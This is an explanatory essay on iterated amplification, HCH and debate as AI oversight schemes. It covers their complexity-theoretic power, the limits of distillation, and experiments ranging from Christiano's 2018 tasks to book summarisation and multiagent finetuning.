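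So learning from the first search and searching again was far better here than running a search twice as long. The comparison leaves out the compute used for the 400,000 searches that supplied the training data, and this omission makes sense only for a program that will play many games. It also covers only one game, on a 9 × 9 board. But it provides a measurement of the gain from repeating the step, which the arguments about teams of people lack.

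According to Anthony and colleagues, the speed of progress depends on how much better the expert is than the apprentice, and on how much of that difference the apprentice learns. The expert's advantage limits what one round can add, but even a small advantage can make repetition worthwhile. Christiano and colleagues similarly note that if ten agents together answer questions only 10 per cent better than one, their answers are still useful for training. A single 10 per cent gain would hardly justify ten times the compute, but 25 rounds that each added 10 per cent would produce a total gain of more than tenfold. Later rounds may add less than the first, however.

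The search in these programs also looks several moves ahead before the network learns from it. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) classifies expert iteration as approximate policy iteration, in which a program repeatedly improves how it plays and trains a network to approximate the result. In the simplest form of policy iteration, each improvement looks only one step ahead. Expert iteration and AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess and shogi, make larger improvements each time.

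The important difference from iterated amplification is that a game has a score. As one commenter on the AlphaGo Zero post observed, somebody wins every simulated game of Go, even if both players move at random. The search can therefore get some information from the rules of the game when the network is still useless, and a network that starts to favour bad moves will lose games. According to OpenAI, expert iteration strengthens an existing training signal, while iterated amplification has to build one from scratch.

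Iterated amplification is partly grounded in facts. In the card example, the overseer looks up the true result of a single shuffle, and all later answers depend on these lookups. But a long calculation doesn't end in a win or loss that would show whether the answer is right. If the overseer's rule for combining answers were wrong, the agent would learn wrong results in every round, and more training would only make it better at reproducing them. After enough rounds the answers might stop changing, as AlphaGo Zero's moves do once the search no longer improves on the network. Developers can then test the Go program against a strong opponent, but for a question about economic policy they would know only that the overseer and the agent agree.

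## Which problems can each scheme solve in principle?

The workers in the earlier examples had fixed budgets, such as eight hours. Complexity theory, a branch of computer science, instead classifies problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the length of the question, n. A budget is polynomial if it grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, and exponential if it grows like 2ⁿ. At n = 100, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

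Five classes of yes-or-no problems matter here:

- P: a program can solve the problem in polynomial time.
- NP: every "yes" answer has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time.
- PSPACE: a program can solve the problem with polynomial memory, however long it takes.
- EXP: a program can solve the problem in exponential time, meaning 2 to the power of some polynomial in n.
- R: some program always finishes with the right answer, with no limit on time or memory.

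Each class contains the ones listed before it. EXP is provably larger than P, and R is provably larger than EXP. Almost all experts believe that P, NP, PSPACE and EXP are all different, but nobody has proved that any of these four differs from the next. A scheme that reaches PSPACE can therefore solve more problems than one that stays in P only if PSPACE is larger than P, as most experts believe.

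### A fixed number of levels

The earlier bound of T + T² + … + Tᵈ⁺¹ steps for a tree with d levels of delegation still applies when each copy's time budget T is polynomial in n. If T = n², the largest term is n⁴ for one level and n⁸ for three. For any fixed d, the total is polynomial, so an ordinary program could run all the copies one after another in polynomial time, and the tree solves only problems in P. A single agent with a large enough polynomial budget can already solve each of these problems, so by this measure adding a fixed number of levels gains nothing.

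Complexity classes are a coarse measure. P includes both problems that take n² steps and problems that take n⁸, which at n = 100 means ten thousand steps and ten million billion. The worker who turned eight hours into 200 made a real gain, even though it doesn't change the class of problems the worker can solve.

Iterated amplification can solve problems outside P only if the number of levels grows with the size of the question. If each copy has two helpers, n levels contain more than 2ⁿ copies, even though each copy does at most a polynomial amount of work.

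Each copy's budget must depend on the length of the original question. If it depended on the length of the question the copy received, a copy could give the next one more time by sending it a longer question. If the first copy received 100 symbols and each copy squared the length, the fourth would receive 10¹⁶ symbols. After a few more levels, the budget would hardly limit the copies' computation.

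### Removing one variable per level

A Boolean formula combines variables, each either true or false, using "and", "or" and "not". A quantified Boolean formula also says, for each variable, whether the formula must hold for every value or only for at least one. For example:

There is an x such that for every y there is a z such that (x or y) and (not-y or z) and (x or not-z).

To decide whether this formula is true, the overseer replaces the first variable with "true" for one copy and "false" for another, and asks each copy whether the resulting formula is true. If the variable came with "there is", the overseer answers yes when at least one copy says yes. If it came with "for every", the overseer answers yes only when both copies do.

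With x true, the first and third brackets hold, and the copy has to decide whether for every y there is a z that makes (not-y or z) true. It asks two copies of its own, one for each value of y. If y is true, z = true works, and if y is false, any z works. Both reply yes, so the copy reports yes. With x false, the other copy needs y, (not-y or z) and not-z all to hold. If y is true, z would have to be both true and false, and if y is false, the first condition fails, so that copy reports no. The top agent needed only one yes, so the formula is true.

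Each copy does little more than write out the formula twice, once with a variable set to true and once with it set to false. After n levels no variables remain, and the copies at the bottom only have to evaluate a formula with every variable already set to true or false. The example takes up to 15 runs. A formula with 100 variables takes up to 2.5 × 10³⁰ runs, but no copy has a harder job than those in the example.

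One step of amplification turns a problem with 100 variables into two problems with 99. The overseer can do somewhat better by removing several variables at once. If the budget allows 1,024 helpers, the overseer can try every combination of values for ten variables, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If each helper can also check 1,024 combinations by itself, one level handles 20 variables, and 100 variables take nine levels. But for a problem with n variables, a polynomial budget covers only a polynomial number of combinations, so each level removes at most a number of variables proportional to log n. With this method, the number of levels still has to grow almost in proportion to n.

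In training, an agent that starts with no knowledge would learn formulas without variables in round 1, formulas with one variable in round 2, and formulas with 100 variables in round 101. The overseer would make two calls for each training answer. (Whether an agent with an unchanged budget could hold those answers is a separate matter.)

A program can translate any PSPACE problem into one of these formulas in polynomial time, so copies with polynomial budgets and polynomially many levels can solve every problem in PSPACE. They can't solve any others, because a computer can simulate the whole tree in polynomial memory. It explores one branch at a time and stores only one unfinished copy per level. Each copy needs at most T units of memory, so a tree with d levels below the root needs at most (d + 1) × T, which is polynomial when d and T are. For 100 variables, the computer would store at most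 101 unfinished copies at once, although the tree contains more than 10³⁰.

Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer proved the general version in 1981 for alternating Turing machines. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer, with a tape, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite set of internal states. An alternating machine can split into several continuations at each step. In some states it accepts if at least one continuation accepts, and in others only if all of them do. These are the overseer's rules for "there is" and "for every". Alternating machines with polynomial time solve exactly the problems in PSPACE. With polynomial memory and no time limit, they solve exactly those in EXP. Branches of a polynomial-memory machine can be exponentially many steps long, so the second theorem suggests that small copies might solve any problem in EXP if nothing limited the depth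 of the tree.

### From PSPACE to EXP

*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (Hubinger, 2020) applies this kind of analysis to several training proposals, including the version of iterated amplification that *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls imitative amplification.

Hubinger assumed that the overseer can carry out any polynomial-time computation and consult the trained model during it, that the model can have any amount of computing power, and that training succeeds perfectly. An optimal model M then satisfies M(Q) = H(Q, M), so it answers each question Q as the overseer H would with M's help. These are the answers HCH gives. A proposal "accesses" a class of problems if, for every problem in the class, the overseer has a polynomial-time strategy that makes every optimal model answer correctly. The overseer doesn't need to be able to check the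 answers. Such results are lower bounds, so a proposal might be stronger than they show.

The post's first result was that weak HCH, in which people exchange only plain text, accesses PSPACE. The overseer writes the contents of a Turing machine's tape into a question. The copy that receives it carries out one step of the machine and passes the new contents to the next copy. This continues until the machine halts, and the copies then pass the answer back up the chain. Because the machine uses only polynomial memory, every message is short enough for an overseer to write out.

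A commenter on Hubinger's post then sketched a proof that weak HCH reaches EXP, and Hubinger replied that a similar proof was already in preparation. A machine that runs for exponential time may fill an exponentially long tape, which nobody could copy into a message. But its steps are easy to number, because even 2¹⁰⁰ has only 31 digits. So each question asks about one small part of the machine at one moment:

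- S(i): what state is the machine in after i steps, and what symbol is under its head?
- C(i, j): what symbol is j places to the right of the head after i steps? (A negative j means to the left.)

To answer S(i), the overseer asks S(i − 1), C(i − 1, −1) and C(i − 1, 1). The reply to S(i − 1) and the machine's rules determine the new state, the symbol the machine wrote in step i, and which way the head moved. The symbol now under the head is the reply to C(i − 1, 1) if the head moved right, the reply to C(i − 1, −1) if it moved left, and the symbol just written if it stayed put.

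To answer C(i, j), the overseer asks S(i − 1) and works out the head's move h, which is −1, 0 or 1. The cell that is now j places from the head was j + h places from it one step earlier. If j + h is 0, the machine has just written in that cell, and the overseer knows the symbol. Otherwise the overseer asks C(i − 1, j + h).

Questions about step 0 are about the original input, which every copy can see. To answer the original question, the overseer asks for the machine's state at a step by which it must have halted.

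Running a machine this way is extremely inefficient. Finding the state after ten steps takes up to 13,859 runs of the overseer, mostly because different copies ask the same questions. The copies ask at most 121 different questions, so storing the answers would avoid nearly all of these runs. Training has a similar effect, because the agent learns the answers about step 0 in the first round, step 1 in the second, and so on up to step 10 in the eleventh.

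But each level of the recursion goes back only one step, so a machine that runs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps needs 2¹⁰⁰ levels. With one level per round, that takes more than 10³⁰ rounds of training, or about 4 × 10²² years at one round per second. This tree is exponentially deep, whereas the tree with 10³⁰ people that 99 rounds could represent was wide and had only 99 levels below the top.

An overseer can sometimes shorten such a recursion by halving the problem, as in the card-shuffling example. If the contents of the tape fit into a message, the overseer can ask one copy what the tape will look like after half the steps, then ask another to continue from there. A run of 2¹⁰⁰ steps then takes 100 levels. Halving shortens Hubinger's chain for PSPACE from exponentially many levels to polynomially many.

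This strategy fails for EXP because the tape may not fit into any message. A cleverer use of plain-text messages is unlikely to help. A tree with polynomially many levels solves only PSPACE problems, so a strategy that handled all of EXP with that many levels would prove that PSPACE and EXP are equal, which almost no expert expects. Iterated amplification with a realistic number of rounds should therefore be compared with PSPACE, since the EXP result applies to HCH, the limit that the rounds never reach.

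### The power of pointers

For strong HCH, the proof assumes that following a pointer to stored data takes little computation. Hubinger stores the Turing machine's tape as a linked list, in which each symbol has pointers to its two neighbours. Each copy receives the machine's state and pointers to the tape around the head, carries out one step, changes a symbol or two, and passes the new state and pointers to the next copy. The message stays short however long the tape becomes, so a chain of copies can simulate any machine that eventually halts, and strong HCH can solve every problem in R.

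Pointers also reduce the number of levels needed for problems in EXP. An overseer can ask one copy for a pointer to the whole tape as it will be after half the steps, then send that pointer to another copy, which continues from there. Each level halves the number of steps a copy must handle, so 2¹⁰⁰ steps need 100 levels instead of 2¹⁰⁰. With pointers and polynomially many levels, the tree can solve every problem in EXP. It can't solve problems outside EXP, because the total work is at most Tᵈ⁺¹, which is at most exponential when d is polynomial. With a fixed number of levels, the total work is still polynomial, so one-step amplification can't solve problems outside P even with pointers.

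The extra power comes from the storage, since the copies are no faster than before. For a problem that needs an exponentially long tape, someone must provide an exponential amount of storage. For all of R, the proof needs unlimited storage, and as the store grows, the addresses eventually become too long for a copy to read.

### How literally to take the classes

Readers of *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* disagreed about what the results mean for real systems. One argued that no physical machine can solve problems outside P, at least in any practical sense. On this view, developers can't build the optimal models in the proofs, and safety arguments that assume such models don't apply to real ones. Hubinger accepted that these arguments don't automatically carry over, but thought this was not necessarily bad news. Developers would need guarantees that also hold for imperfect models.

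Another reader objected to equating people with polynomial-time programs. People can solve small cases of NP-complete problems, such as deciding whether nine short conditions can all hold together, but nobody can multiply a trillion numbers by hand, even though multiplication is in P. Complexity classes describe how work grows as a problem gets larger, while a person with eight hours can do only a fixed amount of work. The same reader found these proofs less convincing than the corresponding proof for debate, because nobody expects a trained system to work by simulating a Turing machine one step at a time.

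The overseer in these proofs follows a mechanical rule and never uses judgement. The proofs show that small copies exchanging short messages can together perform a very large computation. They give no reason to think that a person could find a comparable way to split up a question about economic policy.

### When memory is the limit

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) studies a language model with a limited context length but no limit on its total number of steps. The model can issue a "call", which pauses its context and starts a copy in a fresh one. When the copy issues a "return", the system deletes the copy's context and adds only its answer to the caller's context. The budget S is the maximum length of any single context, and it must be at least the length of the input. The system keeps paused contexts in unlimited external storage.

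The paper's depth D includes the top agent, so D = 1 means no recursion and D = 2 means one level of delegation.

Without recursion, the model can't erase anything, so every word it writes uses up context and a limit on memory is also a limit on time. A model with context length S can solve any problem that takes about S steps, and none that needs much more than S² steps. With polynomial context, it can solve only problems in P.

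A single level of delegation is enough to solve any problem that a computer can solve with memory S, a class called SPACE(S). With polynomial context this class is PSPACE, whereas one level of time-limited copies could solve only problems in P. The results differ because nothing now limits the total number of steps.

In the proof, the top agent does little except issue calls. A copy simulates a Turing machine until its context is nearly full, then summarizes the machine's current state and returns the summary as the text of the next call. The top agent issues that call, and a fresh copy continues the simulation from the summary, without the earlier working. The summaries don't fill up the top agent's context, because issuing a call removes the text of the question from the caller's context.

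This is a relay, like the one in which each helper passed on a comet's position and velocity. A time budget of T steps limits such a relay to about T² steps in total, but a worker with limited memory and unlimited time can organise exponentially many handovers. It could check a formula with 100 variables by trying all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of values in order, storing only the formula, the current combination and a few notes. At a billion combinations per second, this would take about 40 trillion years.

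The single level of delegation helps here by letting the system discard context. Yang and colleagues compare it with a model that uses no copies but periodically summarises its own context and deletes the rest. That model also reaches SPACE(S), and they prove that no method confined to a single context can do better. So in principle, one level of delegation doesn't let a memory-limited agent solve any problem it couldn't solve by summarising its own context well.

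Adding a few more levels doesn't let the tree solve a larger class of problems either. A computer can explore the tree one branch at a time, storing one context per level, so with a fixed number of levels the problem stays in SPACE(S). With polynomially many levels and contexts of polynomial size, the total storage is still polynomial, so the problem stays in PSPACE. A deeper tree may still finish much sooner if its copies work in parallel.

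Unlimited depth reaches TIME(2^O(S)), the problems that take at most 2 to the power of some constant multiple of S steps. With polynomial context, this is all of EXP. One of the paper's two proofs uses recursion from step i to step i − 1, with separate questions for the state, the head's position and the symbol in a given cell. Each context needs room only for the input, a step number, a position and a few replies. The other proof uses alternating machines. Both constructions may need exponential depth, and in the first, the total number of words can be doubly exponential unless the system stores answers for reuse.

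Many systems put more elaborate software around a language model to edit its prompts, run tools or pass subtasks to other models. Yang and colleagues prove that no such controller does better under the same limits, provided the tools also stay within them. If each run can hold at most L symbols, the number of questions it could receive is at most exponential in L. With two possible symbols and L = 10, for example, there are 2,047. A program can list all the questions in a table and go through it repeatedly, filling in an answer whenever the table already has the replies that the run needs. Each useful pass fills at least one entry, so there are at most as many useful passes as entries. The number of passes, the number of entries and the time per entry are each at most 2^O(L), so the total time is too.

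By the same argument, Hubinger's lower bound of EXP for weak HCH is also an upper bound, as long as every chain of questions ends. A copy with polynomial time can hold only polynomially many symbols, so a program can fill in a table of answers to all its possible questions in exponential time.

These theorems assume that every copy can read what it needs. Even with recursion, each call's context must be long enough to hold the text it has to read, as noted in the paper. The theorems also concern idealised models designed for each problem, so they don't show whether training would find such models.

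### Helpers of unlimited power

Debate is a related method in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human judge picks the winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) assumes the judge has polynomial time and the debaters have unlimited computing power. Under these assumptions, even a short debate can solve problems beyond P.

A debate with one statement covers NP, because an agent can present a proof for the judge to check. A time-limited copy might never find the proof, because it can search only polynomially many possibilities. With two statements, the first debater wins if there is an x such that the judge accepts for every reply y. Such debates reach the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of classes between P and PSPACE in which each level allows one more switch between "there is" and "for every". A debate with k statements reaches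 the k-th level, and one with polynomially many statements reaches PSPACE.

A single statement can also set many variables at once. If x stands for 100 variables, a debater with unlimited computing power can name the best combination of values immediately, whereas a tree of time-limited copies needs several levels to search the possible combinations.

Irving and colleagues use counting primes as an example. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She has to say how many are in each half, and answers four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Bob challenges the three. Alice splits them into two from 8 to 11 and one from 12 to 15, and Bob challenges the two. She then claims one prime in 8 and 9 and another in 10 and 11. Bob challenges the claim about 8 and 9, and Alice says that 9 is the prime. The judge has to do only a few additions and check that 9 is 3 ×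 3 to find that Alice is wrong.

An amplification tree splits the range the same way but must follow every branch, so it needs 31 copies for 16 numbers. For numbers below 2¹⁰⁰, a debate needs about 100 challenges, while the tree needs more than 10³⁰ copies. The debate is short because Alice and Bob are assumed to know all the counts already. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, criticise this assumption because it requires the honest debater to simulate exponentially many steps.

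An optimal model in Hubinger's analysis also has unlimited computing power. But it learns to match the answer the overseer would give with the model's help, so this power helps only if the overseer has a strategy that leads to the right answer. A debater, however, can win with a proof that no overseer would have known how to look for.

Debate also requires much less reading than amplification. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits a judge must read. One debater writes down the result of every operation in a computation, and the other points to a single operation that is wrong. For a computation with a million operations, the judge reads 20 bits to find the operation and three more to check it. The paper proves that a number of bits proportional to log n is enough for every problem that an efficient debate can decide. In amplification,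 the top agent may have to use most of its budget to read replies.

All these proofs replace the person with a program, but nobody can write down the program behind a person's judgement. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* models human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without showing how it reached the answers. A proof "relativises" if it still holds when every party can consult such an oracle.

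This requirement makes the second debater necessary. Without the requirement, one untrusted prover would be enough, because a theorem shows that such a prover can convince a polynomial-time checker of any correct answer in PSPACE if the checker may ask random questions. The proof turns the formula into an algebraic expression and evaluates it at numbers other than those representing true and false, where a person's judgement gives no answer. With a randomly chosen oracle, one prover cannot prove every correct answer in PSPACE, but two competing debaters can with any oracle.

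Amplification also passes this test for quantified formulas. The copies only set variables to true or false, and those at the bottom can ask the oracle about the completed case.

### The classes side by side

In this table, depth is the number of levels of delegation below the top agent or, for debate, the number of statements. "Polynomial" means polynomial in the length of the original question. The results for HCH assume that every chain of questions ends.

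| Scheme | Limit on each copy | Depth | Class | Lower bound or exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step amplification, or any fixed number of levels | Polynomial time | Fixed | P | Exact |
| Repeated amplification, plain text | Polynomial time | Polynomial | PSPACE | Exact |
| Weak HCH | Polynomial time | Unlimited | EXP | Hubinger's lower bound, exact with the table argument |
| Repeated amplification with pointers | Polynomial time, unlimited shared storage | Polynomial | EXP | Exact |
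| Strong HCH | Polynomial time, unlimited shared storage | Unlimited | R | Hubinger's lower bound |
| Language model alone | Context S | 0 | Between TIME(S) and about TIME(S²); P if S is polynomial | Exact for polynomial S |
| Language model with shallow recursion | Context S | Fixed, at least 1 | SPACE(S); PSPACE if S is polynomial | Exact |
| Language model with deep recursion | Context S | Unlimited | TIME(2^O(S)); EXP if S is polynomial | Exact |
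| Short debate | Polynomial time for the judge, none for the debaters | k statements | k-th level of the polynomial hierarchy | Exact |
| Long debate | Polynomial time for the judge, none for the debaters | Polynomial | PSPACE | Exact |

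## Can training fit the team's answers into one agent with the same budget?

Rounds of training match levels of delegation only if distillation is perfect, and for many tasks it can't stay perfect over many rounds. With 24 helpers per worker, a perfectly distilled agent from round 4 would give in one eight-hour run the answers that 14,425 workers reached in a combined 115,400 hours. The agent from round 5 would have to do the same for a group about 24 times larger, also in eight hours. Unless there is a much faster way to work out the group's answers, the agent must get some of them wrong.

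### When a small budget is enough

A delegation tree often does far more work than is needed to answer its question. In one of the tasks that Christiano and colleagues used in 2018, the agent receives definitions of 64 variables. The first eight are plain numbers. Each later one is f(y, z), where y and z are earlier variables and f is a fixed table with 64 entries. To find the last variable, the overseer looks up its definition, asks copies of the agent for the values of y and z, and looks up the result in the table. If every later variable depends on the two just before it, the full tree has about 1.2 trillion runs, because different copies repeatedly work out the same variables. Working down the list from the top takes only 64 short steps, so an agent with a modest budget could match the tree's answer exactly.

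Nobody knows a shortcut like this for quantified Boolean formulas. Suppose one run of the agent can check about a million combinations, enough to try every combination for 20 variables. Training can then keep up with the tree through round 21, when the agent learns formulas with 20 variables. The overseer and two copies can still decide a formula with 21 variables, but the agent would need about two million checks to do it alone. Cleverer methods solve many larger formulas, but if P and PSPACE are different, no polynomial-time program solves every formula. The agent can't memorise the answers either, because a network with a billion 16-bit parameters stores only 16 billion bits, and there are about 10³⁰ possible 100-bit questions.

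Amplification still helps after that point, because the overseer and two copies of the agent remain one level ahead of the agent alone. But the gains stop accumulating, because the agent can't learn the answers that the next team would need from it.

Most practical tasks probably lie between these two. In the Hex experiment, a network that picked its moves immediately played about as well as a search that simulated 10,000 games per move. No theorem gives the amount of search that an immediate answer could match on questions about economic policy.

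In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger notes that training leads to HCH only with an infinitely large model, infinite data and infinite training time. To be practical, he adds, the method needs a model that compresses what the amplified system does. But good compression has a drawback for safety, because an agent that finds a method that uses less compute than its teacher's may end up stronger than the teacher. Developers then can't assume that a person helped by an earlier agent can check it.

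### Safety arguments about an agent nobody can build

A commenter on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* objected that no physical machine can solve problems outside P. If the objection holds, nobody can build the ideal agents in schemes such as HCH and debate, and safety arguments about those agents don't cover any agent that developers could train. The commenter acknowledged that the objection assumes P and PSPACE are different.

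Several replies concerned the claim about machines. One reader pointed out that ordinary computers already run algorithms for problems outside P, though these take too long on large problems. The commenter had meant "can in practice", so the two disagreed mostly about wording. Another reader noted that the post treats people as able to solve everything in P, which together with the claim about machines would mean that no machine can solve a problem people can't. The commenter was willing to believe that AI offers at most a polynomial speedup over people. That could still be a very large advantage, since a machine might take n² steps on a task that takes a person n⁴.

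Someone else gave an example in which complexity classes hardly matter. Suppose people have no good program for estimating the efficiency of a wind turbine design, and a general AI system writes a clever new equation solver and runs it. People lacked the program because they hadn't got around to writing it, not because the problem required an exponential amount of computation. A distilled agent's budget may be more than enough for tasks like this, provided training finds the method.

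In the reply most relevant to training, a reader accepted that real agents won't be optimal but argued that knowing what an optimal one would do is still useful. The reader places more trust in reinforcement learning algorithms that provably converge to the best policy, even though the proofs assume unlimited model capacity, computation and data. The comparison only partly holds. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the best policy stays the same, and a larger model can usually get closer to it. In iterated amplification, each round at least doubles the tree the agent has to match, while the agent stays the same size.

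The argument identifies a step missing from the safety case, though it doesn't show that trained agents are dangerous. Much of the case for HCH is that it consists entirely of people, whose conduct developers can influence. An agent that reaches HCH's answers by a shortcut contains no people, so the case covers its answers only where they match HCH's. Where they differ, developers need another reason to trust the agent, as Hubinger acknowledged.

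### Five small tasks in 2018

Christiano and colleagues tested the training loop on five problems for which a computer can work out the right answers. They started with instances of size 8 and increased the size to 64.

| Task | What the agent receives | What it has to find | Requests to the overseer during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated shuffling | A way of shuffling 64 items | Where an item is after up to 63 shuffles | 7,000 |
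| Variable definitions | 64 definitions and the table f | The value of one variable | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | A value of −1, 0 or 1 for each string of six binary digits | The sum over strings that match a pattern such as 0??1?? | 10,000 |
| Labelled groups | 64 points in eight connected groups, with one labelled point in each | The label of a given point's group | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | 64 points joined by 128 one-way links | The distance between two points | 24,000 |

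The hand-written overseer could look up single facts but never saw a whole problem. The model that learned to imitate it replaced it in producing training answers. The agent, a Transformer (the type of network behind today's language models), received all the facts about a problem at once. Whenever the agent reproduced at least 85 per cent of the answers in its training data, the maximum problem size went up by one. The amplified system produced those answers, so this schedule didn't require an answer key.

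For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of network directly on correct answers. Both methods solved all five tasks, and amplification was at worst modestly slower. Direct training needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed the overseer to demonstrate its much simpler job only thousands of times. Amplification reduced the expert's labour because the agent and the imitation overseer produced the training answers themselves, though the agent still trained on at least as many questions.

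Computation per question roughly doubled, because training the agent on each answer about ten times took about as much computation as the handful of calls needed to produce that answer. The agent also processed the facts of each problem once and reused the result for many questions, which gave a speedup of about a factor of ten.

They also tracked accuracy on the shuffling task at each depth of delegation. The amplified system quickly became almost perfect on questions about 2 or 3 shuffles, which need no help from the agent. At every depth the agent was less accurate than the amplified system, because it was learning to imitate that system. The amplified system was slightly less accurate at each depth than the agent was one level below, because it needed several correct answers from the agent. If the agent is right 98 per cent of the time on 16 to 31 shuffles, and its mistakes are independent,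 two answers are both right only 96 per cent of the time, so the amplified system can't be expected to do much better than that on 32 to 63 shuffles.

These tasks put little pressure on the agent's budget. Full delegation takes at most 31 runs of the overseer for the shuffling task and 63 for wildcard search. The variable definitions could produce a tree with a trillion runs, but the researchers chose each variable's inputs at random, so the last variable takes only about 27 runs on average. The agent did compress these trees. Following an item through 63 shuffles takes 63 lookups in a row. The agent had nine layers, six to process the facts and three to answer a question, which is probably too few to do the lookups one at a time, so it must have found a shorter method. Still, a few dozen runs are far fewer than would be needed for the "exponentially large team" that Christiano and colleagues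 hope an agent could eventually approximate.

The shortest-path task has a stranger decomposition, because one of its questions never gets simpler. To find the first step on the route from x to y, the overseer asks the agent that same question. It then gets a second candidate by asking again or picking a random neighbour of x, and keeps whichever is closer to y. Delegation alone would never end, but training can work because the current agent answers straight away, and comparing two candidates tends to improve on its answer, much as search improves on a Go network's first choice of move.

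Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't show whether people can split up real tasks, or whether a model could learn the messier decompositions that people would use. They also simplified training by having the agent copy answers directly. For many important applications, they expected developers to instead learn a reward function from the amplified system's judgements and train the agent to maximise it. They left these changes to future work.

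### Summaries of whole books

Three years later, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, applied the idea to a task that people had to judge. They trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise books, mostly novels, that averaged more than 100,000 words. The model could take in only 2,048 tokens (about 1,500 words) at a time, so a fixed procedure cut each book into passages. The model summarised the passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary was left.

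People wrote example summaries and chose the better of two model-written summaries. At the higher levels they judged a summary only against the shorter summaries it was based on, so they didn't have to read the book. According to Wu and colleagues, collecting the same data from people who had read whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

This repeats the amplification step in one respect. Once the model had learned to summarise passages, its summaries helped people give feedback on the next level up, and one model learned the work of every level. But the researchers never distilled the whole tree into an agent that reads a book and writes its summary. That would have required a much larger context window, and they expected it to save little computation, since most of the work is at the lowest level. Memory was the part of the budget that prevented distillation,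 because an agent that can hold only 1,500 words can't read a whole novel, however well it is trained. Many current models can hold a book of ordinary length, so they don't face this obstacle.

The researchers tested the system on 40 popular books from 2020. Two people read each book and rated the summaries out of seven. Over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries received a six, and over 15 per cent received a five. On average, the model's summaries were still much worse than human-written ones, and many read like lists of events.

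Training on more of the tree brought no clear gain. One model trained only on the opening of each book, summarising 10 to 13 passages and then combining those summaries. It did about as well on complete books as a model trained on every level. Among the largest models, the last one trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than its predecessor. Wu and colleagues suspected that errors from the lower levels were building up. They also noted that each newly trained model writes somewhat different summaries, so the higher levels always receive material unlike their training data. However, further training on passages generally improved the summaries one level up.

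Some mistakes came from splitting the text in a fixed way. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for a character's hand, and the rest of the chapter shows that this is an invitation to dance. The model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Distilling the tree's answers would have taught a new agent the same mistake, even if that agent could read the whole chapter.

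### A company's claim to have repeated the step

The company Deep Cogito says it trains language models by iterated distillation and amplification. Its *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) describes a loop in which a model uses extra computation to reach a better answer and then learns to reach such answers more directly. A footnote compares the amplification step to reasoning at length, verifying answers and sampling several responses. Sampling uses several runs of the same model, but none of these techniques requires splitting a question into parts.

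Deep Cogito's *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) describes the goal as a model that can guess the result of its own reasoning without carrying it out. The company says its largest model, with 671 billion parameters, matched a recent DeepSeek reasoning model while using 60 per cent fewer words to reason. Its *Introducing Cogito v2.1* (2025) again claims lower token use than models of similar ability. The Decoder's *The best open weight LLM from a US company* describes version 2.1 as a fine-tuned DeepSeek model. The article also reproduces a chart in which version 2.1 averages 4,894 tokens per benchmark question, against 9,178 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

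Successful distillation should produce shorter reasoning with no loss of accuracy, but so could other differences between the models. The first two announcements don't give the number of cycles or the score after each one, and they don't compare the result with a model trained once on a similar amount of data. The models may well be good, but we can't tell from these announcements whether repeating the step is the reason.

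*SAGE-32B* (2026) describes a "Distillation and Amplification" pipeline, but it differs from iterated amplification because a DeepSeek model acts as the teacher and supplies the examples. A smaller model can improve a great deal this way without help from copies of itself. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is closer to iterated amplification. When a model fails to solve a problem, another model supplies subquestions as hints, and training then teaches the first model to solve the problem without them. However, this method relies on problems with known answers, which iterated amplification is supposed to do without.

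### What further rounds added

*Multiagent Finetuning* (Subramaniam, Du and colleagues, 2025) separately measured what a group of copies gains, how much of that gain one copy can learn, and what happens when the training is repeated. Three copies of a model answered each problem, read summaries of each other's answers, revised their own, and took a majority vote. The paper calls this debate, although no judge picks a winner. The researchers then trained a model on responses that agreed with the vote, without checking them against the correct answers. They used 500 problems for training and 500 others for testing.

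The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MATH, a set of competition problems from which they took the three easier levels.

| Model | One copy, untrained | Three copies, untrained | One copy, trained on the group's answers | Three copies of the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46.8 | 55.7 | 48.9 | 56.8 |
| Phi-3 | 45.6 | 53.4 | 50.2 | 56.8 |
| Mistral | 16.6 | 18.2 | 17.2 | 19.2 |
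| LLaMA-3 | 46.8 | 51.6 | 48.8 | 52.4 |

Conferring raised accuracy by 2 to 9 points. After training, a single copy kept roughly a quarter to three-fifths of that gain. Three copies of the trained model conferring together scored only 1 to 3 points higher than three untrained copies. Most figures have standard errors of about two points, so the individual differences are uncertain, but the pattern is the same for all four models.

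Results on easier school problems varied more. A single trained copy of LLaMA-3 scored 81.6 per cent, higher than the 78.4 per cent that three untrained copies scored together. Training passed none of the group's gain on to a single copy of GPT-3.5, whose score fell from 75.6 to 75.0 per cent.

With a single trained model, accuracy on MATH levelled off after one round of training and then fell. Subramaniam and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety. A model trained repeatedly on its group's majority answers settles on a narrow range of responses, and copies that respond alike gain little from conferring.

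To prevent this, the researchers kept the copies different by training three models to write first answers and three more to criticise and revise, each on its own past responses. This team kept improving for five rounds, while the version compressed into one agent did not. With Phi-3, the first round raised accuracy from the untrained group's 53.4 per cent to 58.8, and the next four raised it to 66.0, an average of 1.8 points each. Mistral's team gained 4.3 points in the first round and an average of 1.4 in each later one. But all six models have to run for every answer, and the researchers say the method takes substantially more compute than training a single model.

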